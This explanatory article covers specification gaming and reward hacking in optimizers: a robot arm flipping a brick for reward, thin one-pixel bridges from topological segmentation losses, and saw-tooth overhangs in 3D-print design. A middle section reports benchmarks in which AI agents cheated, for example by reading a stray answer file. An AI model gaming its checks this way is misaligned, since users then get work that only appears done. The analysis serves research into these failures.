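# How optimizers satisfy structural constraints with cheap edits that defeat their purpose

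## What it means to satisfy a constraint and miss its purpose

An optimizer is a procedure that searches for the solution with the best score, such as an algorithm that trains a neural network or a program that removes material from a bridge design. Designers often use optimizers to give a whole object some property. For example, they may want a shape that holds together in one piece or a program that gives the right answer on every input. Such properties are hard to score directly, so designers score something easier to measure instead. Sometimes the optimizer finds a small local change that satisfies the measurement without producing the property. Examples have turned up in computer graphics, engineering design, software repair, robotics and the training of language models.

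A much-retold example involves a robot arm and two Lego bricks. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing when its only reward was a 1 for a finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one, so the researchers added smaller rewards for intermediate stages. The arm received the grasping reward whenever the first brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which they assumed was possible only if the gripper held it. In one version, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned the reward by flipping the brick over.

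*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) made the case famous. It describes a task in which the arm had to put a red brick on top of a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick turns over. The wording suggests that more height earned more reward, so a reader asked why the arm had not put the red brick upside down on the blue one, where its bottom face would be higher still. A co-author replied in the comments on LessWrong that the reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm. Stacking the brick upside down would have earned the same reward for a harder movement. The flipping occurred only during the design stage, and Popov and colleagues' final arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

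### Terms, and a condition on costs

A *structural constraint* is a requirement on a property of a whole object or arrangement. For the arm, the constraint was that the gripper should be holding the brick and carrying it to the other brick. The *check* stands in for the constraint during optimization. It can be a score that training raises or lowers, a set of tests, or a program that verifies answers. For the arm, it was the 3 cm rule. The *intent* is the property that the designer wanted the check to secure. Testing for it requires a method not used in the optimization, such as having a person watch a video of the arm.

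An *edit* is the change an optimizer makes to its starting point, such as an image, a program or the position of a brick. *Edit cost* is how much the optimizer must change, use or give up to make the edit. Depending on the case, it is measured in pixels, material, lost performance, tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) or distance from the starting model. A *shortcut* is a solution that passes the check at low edit cost but doesn't achieve what the check was meant to ensure.

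When should a designer expect one? Take every solution that passes the check and divide them into those that meet the intent and those that fail it. The condition for a shortcut is that the cheapest solution that fails the intent costs less than the cheapest one that meets it. With c(x) for the edit cost of a solution x:

min c(x) over solutions that pass and fail the intent < min c(x) over solutions that pass and meet the intent

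Only the easiest member of each group affects the outcome. Upside-down stacking passes the 3 cm rule and fails the intent, but it doesn't matter here because flipping does the same with less effort. Effort must also be measured by what the optimizer has to do. For an arm that learns by trial and error, it is roughly how long the arm takes to discover a movement. The condition describes where the best solution lies, but a weak optimizer may never reach it.

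Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar condition in people. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework score alone. Cheating or copying then raises a single score faster than studying does. But to raise both scores as much as an hour of studying would, the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. The teacher can therefore weight the two scores so that studying is the student's best plan.

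Now suppose cheating and copying count 5 each. Replacing the hour of studying takes 24 minutes of each, or 48 minutes in all, so the student has no reason to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the undesired activities can match the desired one on every measured score for less total effort, no grading rule that rewards higher scores will induce any of the desired activity, however it weights those scores. Adding another measurement can help if honest work improves it anyway and a cheat has to fake it separately, because each fake adds to the total effort of cheating. The proof assumes a student who optimizes perfectly and a teacher who knows all the exchange rates, and most designers of checks can't count on both.

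There is some evidence that effort matters in the same way for current language models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes experiments with five of them in text-based games that let researchers verify whether a model has cheated. For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose steadily with the difficulty of the task. A harder game takes more effort to play honestly, while cheating presumably takes about as much effort as before.

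### Three tests, and a one-character bug fix

It is easy to see shortcuts everywhere once one has the idea, so a genuine case should pass three tests:

- The solution passes the check.
- The change is small by a stated measure.
- An independent test of the intent fails.

The brick example clearly shows a constraint satisfied and its purpose missed. The arm received its reward, and a brick lying upside down on a table is visibly not in a gripper. The example is weaker evidence that the change was small. Krakovna and colleagues call picking up and placing the brick "relatively difficult" and say that the arm "simply" flipped it, which is a plausible judgment rather than a measurement. In other cases the change can be counted, such as a line one pixel wide that joins two halves of a broken shape, or a few deleted lines of code that make a program's tests pass.

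A change that is both tiny and correct is a harder case for the tests. In 2002 the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers securely, fixed a security hole by adding one character. Their code looked up numbered channels of traffic and was supposed to reject any number out of range, but it rejected only numbers "greater than" the count of channels. The fix changed this to "greater than or equal to". Gillmor (2014), in *CVE-2002-0083*, explains that this is correct because numbering starts at 0, so four channels have the numbers 0 to 3, and a request for channel 4 must produce an error.

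Suppose the only check is a test that requests channel 4 when there are four channels. The one-character fix passes. Although the edit is about as small as an edit can be, it is not a shortcut, because it also works with five channels or five hundred and so passes an independent test of the intent.

Another one-character edit to the same line passes the same test. The line also rejects numbers below 0. Changing that 0 to a 9 makes the program return an error for channel 4, as the test requires, but also for every other channel from 0 to 8. Both edits pass the test and change one character, so telling them apart requires an independent test. Correct repairs this small have also occurred since 2002. In February 2026, Linux developers closed a hole that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and Security Boulevard's *Linux Kernel Bug Caused by Single Character Opens Path to Root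 Access* (2026) reports that the fix removed a single character. The patch note, *netfilter* (Fasano and Westphal, 2026), explains that the character was a negation, which had made the code skip exactly the items it should have processed.

### A check that admits many solutions, and a cost that selects among them

The two edits to OpenSSH's line show that a check can accept bad solutions along with good ones. For an optimizer to end up with a bad one, something must also favour it, and in many known cases that is the training method.

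Most of the optimizers discussed here train neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network is doing. The *gradient* of the loss gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and *gradient descent* repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a *reward*, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of general data. It starts from that model's weights, so distance from the starting model is a natural measure of how large an edit is.

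D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied the first half of the problem, a check that admits too much. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples kept back from training), and they compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. They trained models for medical imaging, language and other uses, changing only arbitrary details such as the random numbers used to start training. These models scored about the same on held-out data but differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour with specially designed inputs.

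Suppose the check is a single equation, a + b = 2. Infinitely many pairs satisfy it. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) proves that, for problems of this kind, gradient descent on the squared error reaches the solution closest to its starting point. From (0, 0) it ends at (1, 1), and from (3, 0) it ends at (2.5, −0.5). If the designer had (2, 0) in mind, neither run reaches it, although it also satisfies the equation.

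Something similar holds for reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, in a simplified setting with a pass-or-fail reward, a standard reinforcement learning method converges to the always-passing model closest to the starting model. Closeness here means low KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The idea behind the proof is that training discards failing answers and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions.

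Suppose a model starts out giving an honest correct answer 2% of the time, a fake that passes the check 6% of the time, and a failing answer otherwise. If training eliminates the failing answers and keeps the passing ones in the same proportions, the trained model fakes three times in four. Its KL divergence from the starting model is about 2.5, against 3.9 for a model that always answers honestly, and both earn full reward. Shenfeld and colleagues were studying why reinforcement learning makes models forget less of what they knew than training on outside examples does, and staying close to the starting model helps with that. Their theorem implies that the same tendency to stay close favours a fake the model already tends to produce, but they did not test this.

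Repeated runs should show whether an optimizer favors easier solutions or the check is merely loose. If the check is loose and nothing favors one passing solution over another, the runs should produce different solutions, as D'Amour and colleagues found. If the optimizer favors easier solutions, the runs should tend toward the same kind.

A designer can tighten the check until the shortcut no longer passes, or make the intended solution easier to find. For the bricks, Krakovna and colleagues would tighten the check by also requiring that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick, but they warn that it is easy to miss one such criterion. Popov and colleagues made the intended solution easier to find, although they were trying to speed up learning, not prevent the flip. They started attempts at points along a successful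 movement, some with the brick already in the gripper. The reward for a finished stack was then enough, so they needed no separate reward for grasping that a flip could earn.

### Reward hacking and specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. By 2020 they had collected around 60 examples in a list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which covers evolutionary algorithms as well as reinforcement learning and is meant for clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. They acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell an undesirable novelty like the flipped brick from a welcome one like Move 37, which surprised human experts when the program AlphaGo played it in a game of Go. An independent test of the intent settles many cases, provided the designer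 can say what the intent was.

Shortcuts, which use a small change to meet a requirement on a whole object, are a narrower class than specification gaming. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent that received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course went round in circles hitting the same ones. This was specification gaming but not a shortcut, because the agent stopped racing rather than making such a change.

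When the check is a reward, the problem is usually called *reward hacking*, which loosely means obtaining a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Shortcuts in reinforcement learning are one kind of reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, which compares the proxy reward that the optimizer works on with the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They show that over the full range of possible behaviours, including randomized ones, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, so such a strong guarantee is practically never available. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as earning less true reward than some baseline system did. By that standard, the flipped brick hardly counts if the baseline is an untrained arm,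 which stacks no bricks either. The looser sense is more useful for shortcuts, because many of them leave things no worse than before but fail to achieve what passing the check seemed to indicate.

Reward hacking in the broad sense is common in current AI agents. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents difficult tasks with an easy opportunity to cheat, such as a stray file containing the answer. Averaged over ten kinds of task, Grok 4.7 had the highest rate of cheating, 77.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest, 11.2%. Explicit reminders not to cheat could lower the rate substantially but did not reliably prevent cheating. These rates include failed attempts and don't account for edit size, so they don't measure how often agents take shortcuts in particular. *CheatBench* also illustrates how the definition of cheating depends on what the user wants. Looking up an existing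 proof is fine if the user just wants the proof, but it is cheating if the user asked for independent work.

Two related ideas are easy to confuse with these. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use "shortcut" for any decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, whether or not it is a small edit. Goal misgeneralisation can arise even when the specification is correct. DeepMind (2022) illustrates it with an agent that learns to follow an expert around a course of coloured spheres. In such cases, the fault lies in what the system carried over from training to a new situation, and a better check during training might not have caught it.

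## Image segmentation: connectivity restored by one-pixel lines

Segmenting an image means deciding whether each pixel belongs to some structure, such as a blood vessel, or to the background. A neural network usually gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1, and the pixels that score above 0.5 form the predicted shape, or *mask*. Training compares the scores with a *ground truth*, normally a mask that an expert drew.

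For many structures, the most important property of the mask is which parts connect. Blood-flow simulations need unbroken vessels, and route planners need unbroken roads. In microscope images of brain tissue, thin membranes separate neurons, so a small break in a segmented membrane merges two neurons.

The usual losses add up the errors of individual pixels. Cross-entropy penalises each pixel according to how little probability the network gave to the right label. The Dice loss is 1 minus the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between a predicted mask P and the true mask T:

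Dice = 2|P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|)

|P| is the number of pixels in P. A break a few pixels long barely changes either loss, and thin vessels contribute little to either. *Beyond Volume Overlap* (Velasquez, Puyol-Antón and Arbeláez, 2026) measured the effect on 200 heart scans, using a standard network trained on both losses to find the coronary arteries. The network missed 39.5% of the surface of the thinnest branches but only 4.5% of the surface of the thickest. The thinnest branches hold just 1.2% of the vessel volume, so the average Dice score was still 81 out of 100. The number of separate pieces was wrong by about six per scan.

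### Betti numbers and persistent homology

Topologists describe connectivity with *Betti numbers*. β₀ is the number of connected pieces, and β₁ is the number of holes or loops. In three dimensions, β₂ is the number of enclosed cavities. If the segmentation of a single vessel has β₀ = 2, the network has split the vessel in two.

A Betti number makes a poor loss because it is a whole number. It drops from 2 to 1 when two pieces touch, but does not change as they get closer. Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes gradually, and *persistent homology* provides one. It lowers a threshold from 1 to 0, keeps the pixels that score at least the threshold, and records the thresholds at which each piece or hole appears (its *birth*) and disappears (its *death*).

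Suppose a vessel three pixels wide should fill the whole of this grid of scores, but the network is unsure about the middle column:

```
0.8  0.7  0.2  0.6  0.7
0.9  0.8  0.3  0.7  0.8
0.8  0.7  0.2  0.6  0.7
```

At a threshold of 0.9, one pixel on the left appears, marking the birth of the first piece. At 0.8 its neighbours join it, and the pixel at the right-hand end of the middle row appears on its own, marking the birth of a second piece. Both pieces grow until the threshold reaches 0.6. At 0.3 the centre pixel appears and connects them. By convention the younger piece dies in a merger, so the right-hand piece has a birth of 0.8 and a death of 0.3, while the left-hand piece never dies.

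Cutting the scores at 0.5 shows only that the vessel is in two pieces. The pair (0.8, 0.3) also shows how deep the gap is. If the centre pixel had scored 0.45, the vessel would still be in two pieces, but a much smaller increase in that pixel's score would join them.

### A loss made of births and deaths

Hu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Topology-Preserving Deep Image Segmentation*, turned these pairs into a loss. Their method computes the pairs for the prediction and for the ground truth, then matches the two sets so that the total squared distance is as small as possible:

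L_topo = Σ [birth(p) − birth(p\*)]² + [death(p) − death(p\*)]²

The sum runs over the prediction's pairs p, and p\* is the match of p. A surplus pair has no match in the ground truth, so the method matches it to the nearest point where birth equals death, which represents a piece that vanishes as soon as it appears. In the grid, (0.8, 0.3) is matched to (0.55, 0.55), and the loss is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Hu and colleagues add this loss, weighted by λ, to the cross-entropy. They prove that when L_topo is zero, the mask has the same Betti numbers as the ground truth.

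Each birth or death happens at one pixel, called a *critical pixel*, and the loss depends only on the scores of those pixels. In the grid, they are the centre pixel, where the right-hand piece dies, and the pixel at the right-hand end, where it was born. The derivative of the loss is −0.5 for the centre pixel and +0.5 for the end pixel, so gradient descent raises the centre pixel's score and lowers the end pixel's. The derivative is zero for the other 13 pixels, including the two above and below the centre, which score 0.2 and are equally part of the gap.

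### Ten pixels instead of seventy

Now take a vessel 7 pixels wide and 200 long, with a gap 10 pixels long across its full width. The topological loss closes the gap as follows:

1. As the threshold falls, the two halves join along the path whose weakest pixel is the strongest. That weakest pixel is the critical one.
2. Gradient descent raises its score until some other pixel is the weakest.
3. The new weakest pixel becomes critical, and training raises that one in turn.
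4. Once all the pixels on one path score above 0.5, the mask is in one piece. When the path is as bright as the fainter half of the vessel, the surplus pair is gone, and the gradient that came from it is gone too.

The algorithm in *Explicit topological priors for deep-learning based image segmentation using persistent homology* (Clough, Oksuz and colleagues, 2019) carries out this chain. It fills in a critical pixel, recomputes the births and deaths, and finds the next critical pixel, until it has five pixels for each end of a feature's lifetime. It only then passes a gradient to the network. This repairs a path faster but doesn't require a wider path.

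A full repair of the gap adds 70 pixels, and a bridge one pixel wide adds 10. Both leave one connected piece. The Dice coefficient is 0.974 with the gap open, 0.978 with the bridge and 1.000 with the full repair. If the designer wanted a vessel of the right width, the smallest edit that achieves this adds 70 pixels, while the smallest that passes the check but leaves the vessel too narrow adds 10.

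All ten pixels of the bridge belong to the vessel, so adding them makes the mask slightly more accurate. But a connected mask suggests that the vessel can carry blood.

The cross-entropy or Dice loss continues to push on the other 60 pixels. But it was already pushing on all 70 and the gap still formed, perhaps because the vessel is faint there. Filling in the 60 pixels would also improve the loss very little. In an image with twenty such vessels, they lower the Dice coefficient by about 0.001. A network uses the same weights for every pixel, so a change that raises one pixel's score tends to raise the scores of similar pixels nearby, which works against a thin bridge. The sparse gradient therefore makes a one-pixel bridge possible but not inevitable. Whether anyone could have predicted the bridge from the gradient is a separate question.

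### Thin bridges in practice, and what they do to blood flow

In *Topology-Guaranteed Image Segmentation*, Li, Tai and Liu (2026) show such bridges in real images. An ordinary network left the vessels in a retinal photograph in several pieces. Adding a penalty based on persistent homology joined the pieces with lines one pixel wide. Li and colleagues also built the penalty into a traditional segmentation method, which has no network to train, and applied it to bladder scans and aerial photographs of roads. They report that this usually produced a one-pixel line, or a one-pixel hole where the target shape required a hole. For trained networks, they say only that very thin lines may appear, which fits the effect of shared weights. Their evidence is a set of pictures, with no count of how often these lines and holes appear.

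They warn that artificially thin vessels could spoil the analysis of blood flow and mislead doctors, but they do not measure the harm. A rough calculation suggests it could be large. By Poiseuille's law, resistance to smooth flow through a round pipe is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the radius, so a stretch of vessel at one-seventh of its proper width resists flow 7⁴ = 2,401 times as strongly. In the example, 10 of the 200 pixels of length are this thin, so the whole vessel resists flow about 121 times as strongly as it should. A simulation at the same pressure would give less than 1% of the true flow.

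The bridge may be worse than the gap for some purposes. As Velasquez and colleagues point out, software that detects narrowed arteries by following their centrelines fails on broken masks. With the bridge in place, the software could run, but it would report a severe narrowing in a healthy artery.

Shit, Paetzold and colleagues (2020) argue in *clDice* that limited errors in a vessel's radius are tolerable because they don't affect diagnosis, whereas a missing segment of a brain vessel can look like a stroke. A sevenfold error is too large to count as limited, so their view is compatible with treating width as important. The thin bridge is an adequate repair for someone who only wants a map of which vessels join which, but it fails for blood flow, much as a thin link in a load-bearing part fails under force.

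### A penalty that includes width

Li and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps persistent homology but changes what it measures at the critical pixels. The ordinary version of their penalty for a surplus piece is the score at the birth pixel minus the score at the death pixel. The width-aware version replaces the first score with a smoothed maximum over a small disc around the birth pixel, and the second with a smoothed minimum over a disc around the death pixel.

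In the grid above, the death pixel scores 0.3, but the minimum around it is 0.2. To bring the penalty to zero, training must now raise the pixels above and below the centre as well. The smoothing spreads the gradient over the disc and gives darker pixels more of it. The weight of a pixel with score u is proportional to exp(−u/ε), where ε controls the amount of smoothing. With the paper's setting of ε = 0.0625, a pixel at 0.2 gets about five times as much of the gradient as a pixel at 0.3, and pixels that are already bright get almost none.

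Li and colleagues tested the two penalties on four networks and two sets of images. The first set shows neurons, and the error is in the number of pieces. The second shows the bladder wall, which should form a ring, and the error is in the number of holes. Lower is better:

| Network | Neurons: no penalty | Neurons: ordinary | Neurons: width-aware | Bladder: no penalty | Bladder: ordinary | Bladder: width-aware |
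|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PottsMGNet | 0.293 | 0.309 | 0.292 | 0.450 | 0.433 | 0.333 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 0.303 | 0.300 | 0.291 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.408 |
| UNet++ | 0.269 | 0.263 | 0.252 | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| SegFormer | 0.283 | 0.287 | 0.281 | 0.117 | 0.183 | 0.067 |

The width-aware penalty gave the lowest error in seven of the eight comparisons. The ordinary penalty gave a higher error than no penalty in three of them. The width-aware penalty raised Dice scores by less than 0.6 points out of 100 and worsened one measure of boundary error for UNet++ on the bladder images.

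These gains are modest and come from little data. The neuron test set has only six images, and the results include no measure of variation between training runs. The original complaint was about thin lines in blood vessels, but neither set contains vessels. None of the measurements covers the width of repaired connections.

The method also has limits that its authors acknowledge. It uses the same disc everywhere, although vessels differ in width, and they hope to have a network predict the right size for each place. In the network experiments the radius was 1, presumably one pixel, so the disc reaches only the pixels next to a critical pixel. That rules out a one-pixel line but falls far short of enforcing a width of seven. Someone must also specify in advance how many pieces and holes the shape should have, and computing the births and deaths is slow.

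### What other repairs make expensive

*Centrelines.* The loss that Shit and colleagues propose, clDice, starts by thinning each mask to its *skeleton*, a line along its middle. It then computes two fractions: how much of the predicted skeleton lies inside the true mask, and how much of the true skeleton lies inside the predicted mask. Their harmonic mean is the clDice score:

clDice = 2ab / (a + b), where a = |S_P ∩ T| / |S_P| and b = |S_T ∩ P| / |S_T|

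S_P and S_T are the skeletons of the predicted and true masks. In the vessel example, ignoring small effects at the ends, the open gap leaves a = 1 and b = 190/200, which gives a clDice of 0.974. A one-pixel bridge along the centreline raises b to 1 and the score to 1.000. clDice therefore constrains the bridge's position but not its width. Shit and colleagues argue that clDice needs the fewest new correct pixels to guarantee the right topology. They present this as a strength because it makes the measure robust to noisy labels, but it also means that a thin bridge can earn full score with few added pixels.

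To limit this problem, the clDice paper combines clDice with ordinary Dice and gives clDice at most half the weight, since the goal is a segmentation and not just a centreline. With equal weights, the bridge removes 57% of the combined loss that the gap causes. *vesselFM-CT* (2026) states more generally that losses of this family reduce vessels to centrelines and have to be combined with a loss such as Dice to be competitive. Later losses in the family account for some of the vessel's width. One weights the centreline by the vessel's radius, and another thickens the true centreline into a tube and rewards covering it. With a tube three pixels wide, the bridge would need 30 pixels instead of 10.

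Schacht, Greving and colleagues (2025) object in *ContextLoss* that earlier methods concentrate on single pixels or lines one pixel wide. Their method finds the part of the true skeleton that the prediction misses, then adds a penalty to all the vessel pixels closest to that part. In the example, that would be roughly all 70 pixels of the gap. On retinal images, the method left 44% fewer missed connections than clDice, by a measure that counts pieces only within the true vessels.

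As a side effect, predictions came out slightly too thick. At the setting that gave the 44% improvement, the Dice score was 80.6, against 82.2 for clDice. The extra penalty also depends on the missed skeleton, so it would switch off if a thin bridge covered the centreline. Training is less likely to produce such a bridge, because it works to fill the full width of the gap from the start.

Velasquez and colleagues penalise each missing point of the vessel's surface in proportion to its distance from the nearest predicted vessel. In a flat version of the example, the missing surface points are on average 3 pixels from the prediction when the gap is open. Drawing a line along the middle of the gap reduces this average only to 2.4 pixels.

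Valverde, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-Quality Image Segmentation*, change the scores before computing the loss. Each vessel pixel takes the lowest score among the vessel pixels in a small window around it, and each background pixel takes the highest score among nearby background pixels. One badly classified pixel therefore raises the loss for nearby pixels of the same class.

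This removes the benefit of a thin bridge. With a window of 3 × 3 pixels, every pixel of the bridge still has a missing vessel pixel next to it, so it still counts as missing. A bridge along the middle of the gap doesn't help until it is three pixels wide. Valverde and colleagues found that the best window was roughly as wide as the vessels. It was 9 pixels wide for vessels with a median width of 9.7 pixels, and 7 pixels wide for vessels with a median width of 7.2 pixels.

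The method needs three lines of code and added about 1.5 seconds to a 55-second training pass, whereas a pass with Hu and colleagues' loss function took 25 minutes. It worsened results on brain scans with very small lesions, perhaps because it favours smooth, coherent shapes.

The vessel example allows a direct comparison of these penalties. The last column gives the share of the gap's penalty that a one-pixel bridge along the centreline removes, assuming that every score is exactly 0 or 1:

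| Penalty | What it makes expensive | Removed by the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Topological loss (Hu and colleagues) | A separate piece | 100% |
| clDice alone (Shit and colleagues) | Missing centreline | 100% |
| Dice and clDice in equal parts | Missing centreline and missing area | 57% |
| Surface term (Velasquez and colleagues) | Missing wall, by distance | 20% |
| Dice alone | Missing area | 15% |
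| Neighbour penalty, 3 × 3 window (Valverde and colleagues) | Any missing pixel nearby | 0% |

Births and deaths leave out position as well as width. Oner, Garin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Persistent Homology with Improved Locality Information for more Effective Delineation* that in a black-and-white ground truth, every piece and loop has the same birth and death. The pairs then give only the number of features, so the loss can match a feature to the wrong counterpart. In one synthetic road map, a real road had a break and a false road closed an extra loop. Even an improved version of the loss matched the false loop to a real one elsewhere. Their remedy makes birth and death depend partly on position.

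### The case for topological losses

Defenders of these losses propose using them alongside an ordinary pixel loss. *MSSSeg* (2025) describes the sparse gradient as a targeted correction, which fixes the pixels that cause a break and leaves the rest of the prediction unchanged. On this view, everything else is deliberately left to the pixel loss, so the connectivity loss doesn't also need to produce the right width.

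On six sets of images, including neurons, retinal vessels, roads and cracks, Hu and colleagues found that the combination reduced the error in the number of loops by between 57% and 87% compared with DIVE, an earlier network on which they modelled their own. Pixel accuracy fell on all six, but by at most 0.73 percentage points. They suggest it fell because the loss makes the network train too hard on places near critical pixels.

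Clough and colleagues segmented heart scans in which the muscle of the left ventricle should form a ring. Their loss requires only the expected Betti numbers, so a network can train on unlabelled scans. With 20 labelled and 400 unlabelled scans, the share of masks with the right topology rose from 69.1% to 77.4%, and the Dice score stayed about the same. Tripling the weight of the topological term raised the share to 82.9% but lowered Dice from 0.739 to 0.730. With 400 labelled scans, the loss at its original weight made almost no difference, which suggests that it helps most when labels are scarce.

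An independent comparison by Valverde and colleagues, on 13 sets of images, was less favourable to Hu and colleagues' topological loss. On retinal vessels the loss reduced the error in the number of pieces from 10.8 to 8.1, but on lung vessels, nerve fibres and two sets of cracks and mortar lines it increased the error. The test was somewhat unfair, because the loss is so slow that they used it for only part of the training, in some cases for 3 to 5 passes out of 1,000. clDice did much worse on the retinal vessels, with an error of 36.6, although Shit and colleagues had found improvements on almost every set they tried. The neighbour penalty reduced the error to 6.9 on its own, to 6.4 when combined with the topological loss, and to 5.4 when combined with clDice.

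Most of these gains are in Betti numbers, which a one-pixel bridge improves exactly as much as a full repair does. Velasquez and colleagues come closer to distinguishing the two, because they report missing vessel surface as well as the number of pieces. When they trained three networks further with clDice, the error in the number of pieces fell by 16% to 29%, but the amount of missing surface fell by only 1% to 5%. With their own surface-based loss function, the corresponding reductions were 32% to 45% and 18% to 29%. Missing surface includes whole branches that the networks never detected, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the clDice repairs were thin. The clDice results do show that a mask can become much better connected while most of the missing vessel stays missing.

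## Structures for 3D printing: saw-toothed undersides and point hinges

Engineers often design load-bearing parts, such as beams and brackets, with *topology optimization*. A computer divides the available space into small cells, called elements, and decides how much material to put in each. The result is a picture of solid and empty elements, similar to a segmentation mask. Engineers can also require that the part be 3D-printable, but the optimizer sometimes satisfies this rule by changing only a thin strip of the picture.

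Every element e has a density ρ_e between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The computer applies the expected loads F and calculates the displacements U with the finite-element method, which solves for the movement of the elements' corners, called *nodes*. The product F·U is the *compliance*, and a stiff part has a low one. In its standard form, the problem is:

minimise F·U over the densities, subject to Σ v_e ρ_e ≤ f V and 0 ≤ ρ_e ≤ 1

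Here v_e is the volume of an element, V is the volume of the whole design space, and f is the fraction of V that the part may fill. Most methods solve this problem by following gradients, as in neural network training.

A printer can only make an element solid or leave it empty, so the usual model discourages intermediate densities by making stiffness proportional to the cube of the density, ρ³. An element of density 0.5 then uses half the material of a solid one but provides only an eighth of the stiffness. Most methods also apply a *filter*, which replaces each density with an average over its neighbourhood, and then a *projection*, which pushes the averages back towards 0 or 1.

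### The 45-degree rule

A 3D printer builds a part in horizontal layers from the bottom up. A surface with nothing beneath it, called an overhang, may sag or warp during printing. *Overhang penalization in additive manufacturing via phase field structural topology optimization* (Garcke, Lam and colleagues, 2021) reports that practitioners usually assume an underside needs support if it is less than 45 degrees from horizontal. They reason that at 45 degrees the previous layer supports about half the area of each new layer. The exact limit depends on the printer and the material, and some engineers use 40 degrees.

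The printer can add temporary supports, but these use material and time, and removing them can damage the part. Designers therefore want the optimizer to find a part that supports itself. This is a structural constraint, because whether material can be printed depends on what lies below it, all the way down to the base plate. The angle of a surface is much easier to calculate, so many methods check that instead.

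Qian (2017), in *Undercut and Overhang Angle Control in Topology Optimization*, uses the following quantity:

P = ∫ H(b·∇ρ / |∇ρ| − cos 45°) (b·∇ρ) dx

The vector b points upwards, and ∇ρ points in the direction density rises fastest. An underside has air below and material above, so b·∇ρ is positive there. H is a smoothed step that is close to 1 where the underside is flatter than 45 degrees and close to 0 elsewhere. In a two-dimensional design, P is therefore the total horizontal length of the undersides that are too flat, and the constraint keeps it below a small allowance.

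Allaire, Dapogny and colleagues (2021), in *Shape optimization and additive manufacturing*, show how checks of this kind can go wrong on the MBB beam, a standard test problem in which a long beam carries a load at its centre. The stiffest design had large, nearly horizontal bars. They then gave equal weight to compliance and a penalty on flat undersides, each measured relative to its value for that design. The bars stayed in place, but their undersides became saw-toothed.

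The sides of the teeth approximately satisfied the angle rule, but the tips did not, and a printer would have to start each tip in mid-air. Engineers call this the *dripping effect* because the teeth look like drops hanging from the bar.

### How little the teeth cost

Take a flat underside of length L and replace it with triangular teeth of height h whose sides slope at 45 degrees. Each tooth is 2h wide and has area h², and there are L/2h of them:

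added area = (L / 2h) × h² = Lh / 2

new length of underside = √2 L ≈ 1.41 L

With L = 100 mm and h = 1 mm, the 50 teeth have a total area of 50 mm², which adds 5% to the area of a bar 10 mm thick. Teeth 0.1 mm high would add only 0.5%. The added material tends to zero as the teeth shrink, but they lengthen the boundary by 41 mm whatever their size.

The teeth nearly eliminate the measured violation. If each tip is rounded to a radius of 0.05 mm, only about 0.07 mm of its width is flatter than 45 degrees, so P falls from 100 mm to about 3.5 mm. In one set of Qian's tests at 45 degrees, the allowance was 0.5 for a part 12 units wide, or about 4% of the width, so an underside like this one would pass.

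Now suppose the bar rests on a post at each end, and the designer fills the two upper corners of the opening with triangles 50 mm wide and 50 mm high. The underside becomes an arch with straight 45-degree sides, which the printer can build outwards from the posts. This takes 2,500 mm² of material, 50 times as much as the teeth. Other printable designs, such as ones with slanted struts, may use less material, but they still have to extend down to something solid. The teeth can be as small as the filter and the elements allow.

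### Torn supports and surface energy

Garaigordobil and colleagues (2021), in *On preventing the dripping effect of overhang constraints in topology optimization*, trace the teeth to the early stages of optimization. Their method moves a square window, or *mask*, across the design and estimates the surface angle inside it. When the mask is very small, many thin supports form under the horizontal bars while most elements still have intermediate densities. The filter and projection then break these supports, leaving triangular stumps. The stumps remain because they violate the angle rule only at their tips and hardly affect stiffness, while removing them properly would require rearranging bars that carry much of the load.

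If this is right, a larger starting mask should prevent teeth. Garaigordobil and colleagues tried ten starting sizes on the MBB beam, from 3 × 3 to 21 × 21 elements, and shrank the mask in steps to 3 × 3. Starting sizes up to 7 × 7 left many teeth, sizes from 9 × 9 to 13 × 13 left fewer, and sizes of 15 × 15 or more left none. A cantilever (a beam fixed at one end) showed the same pattern.

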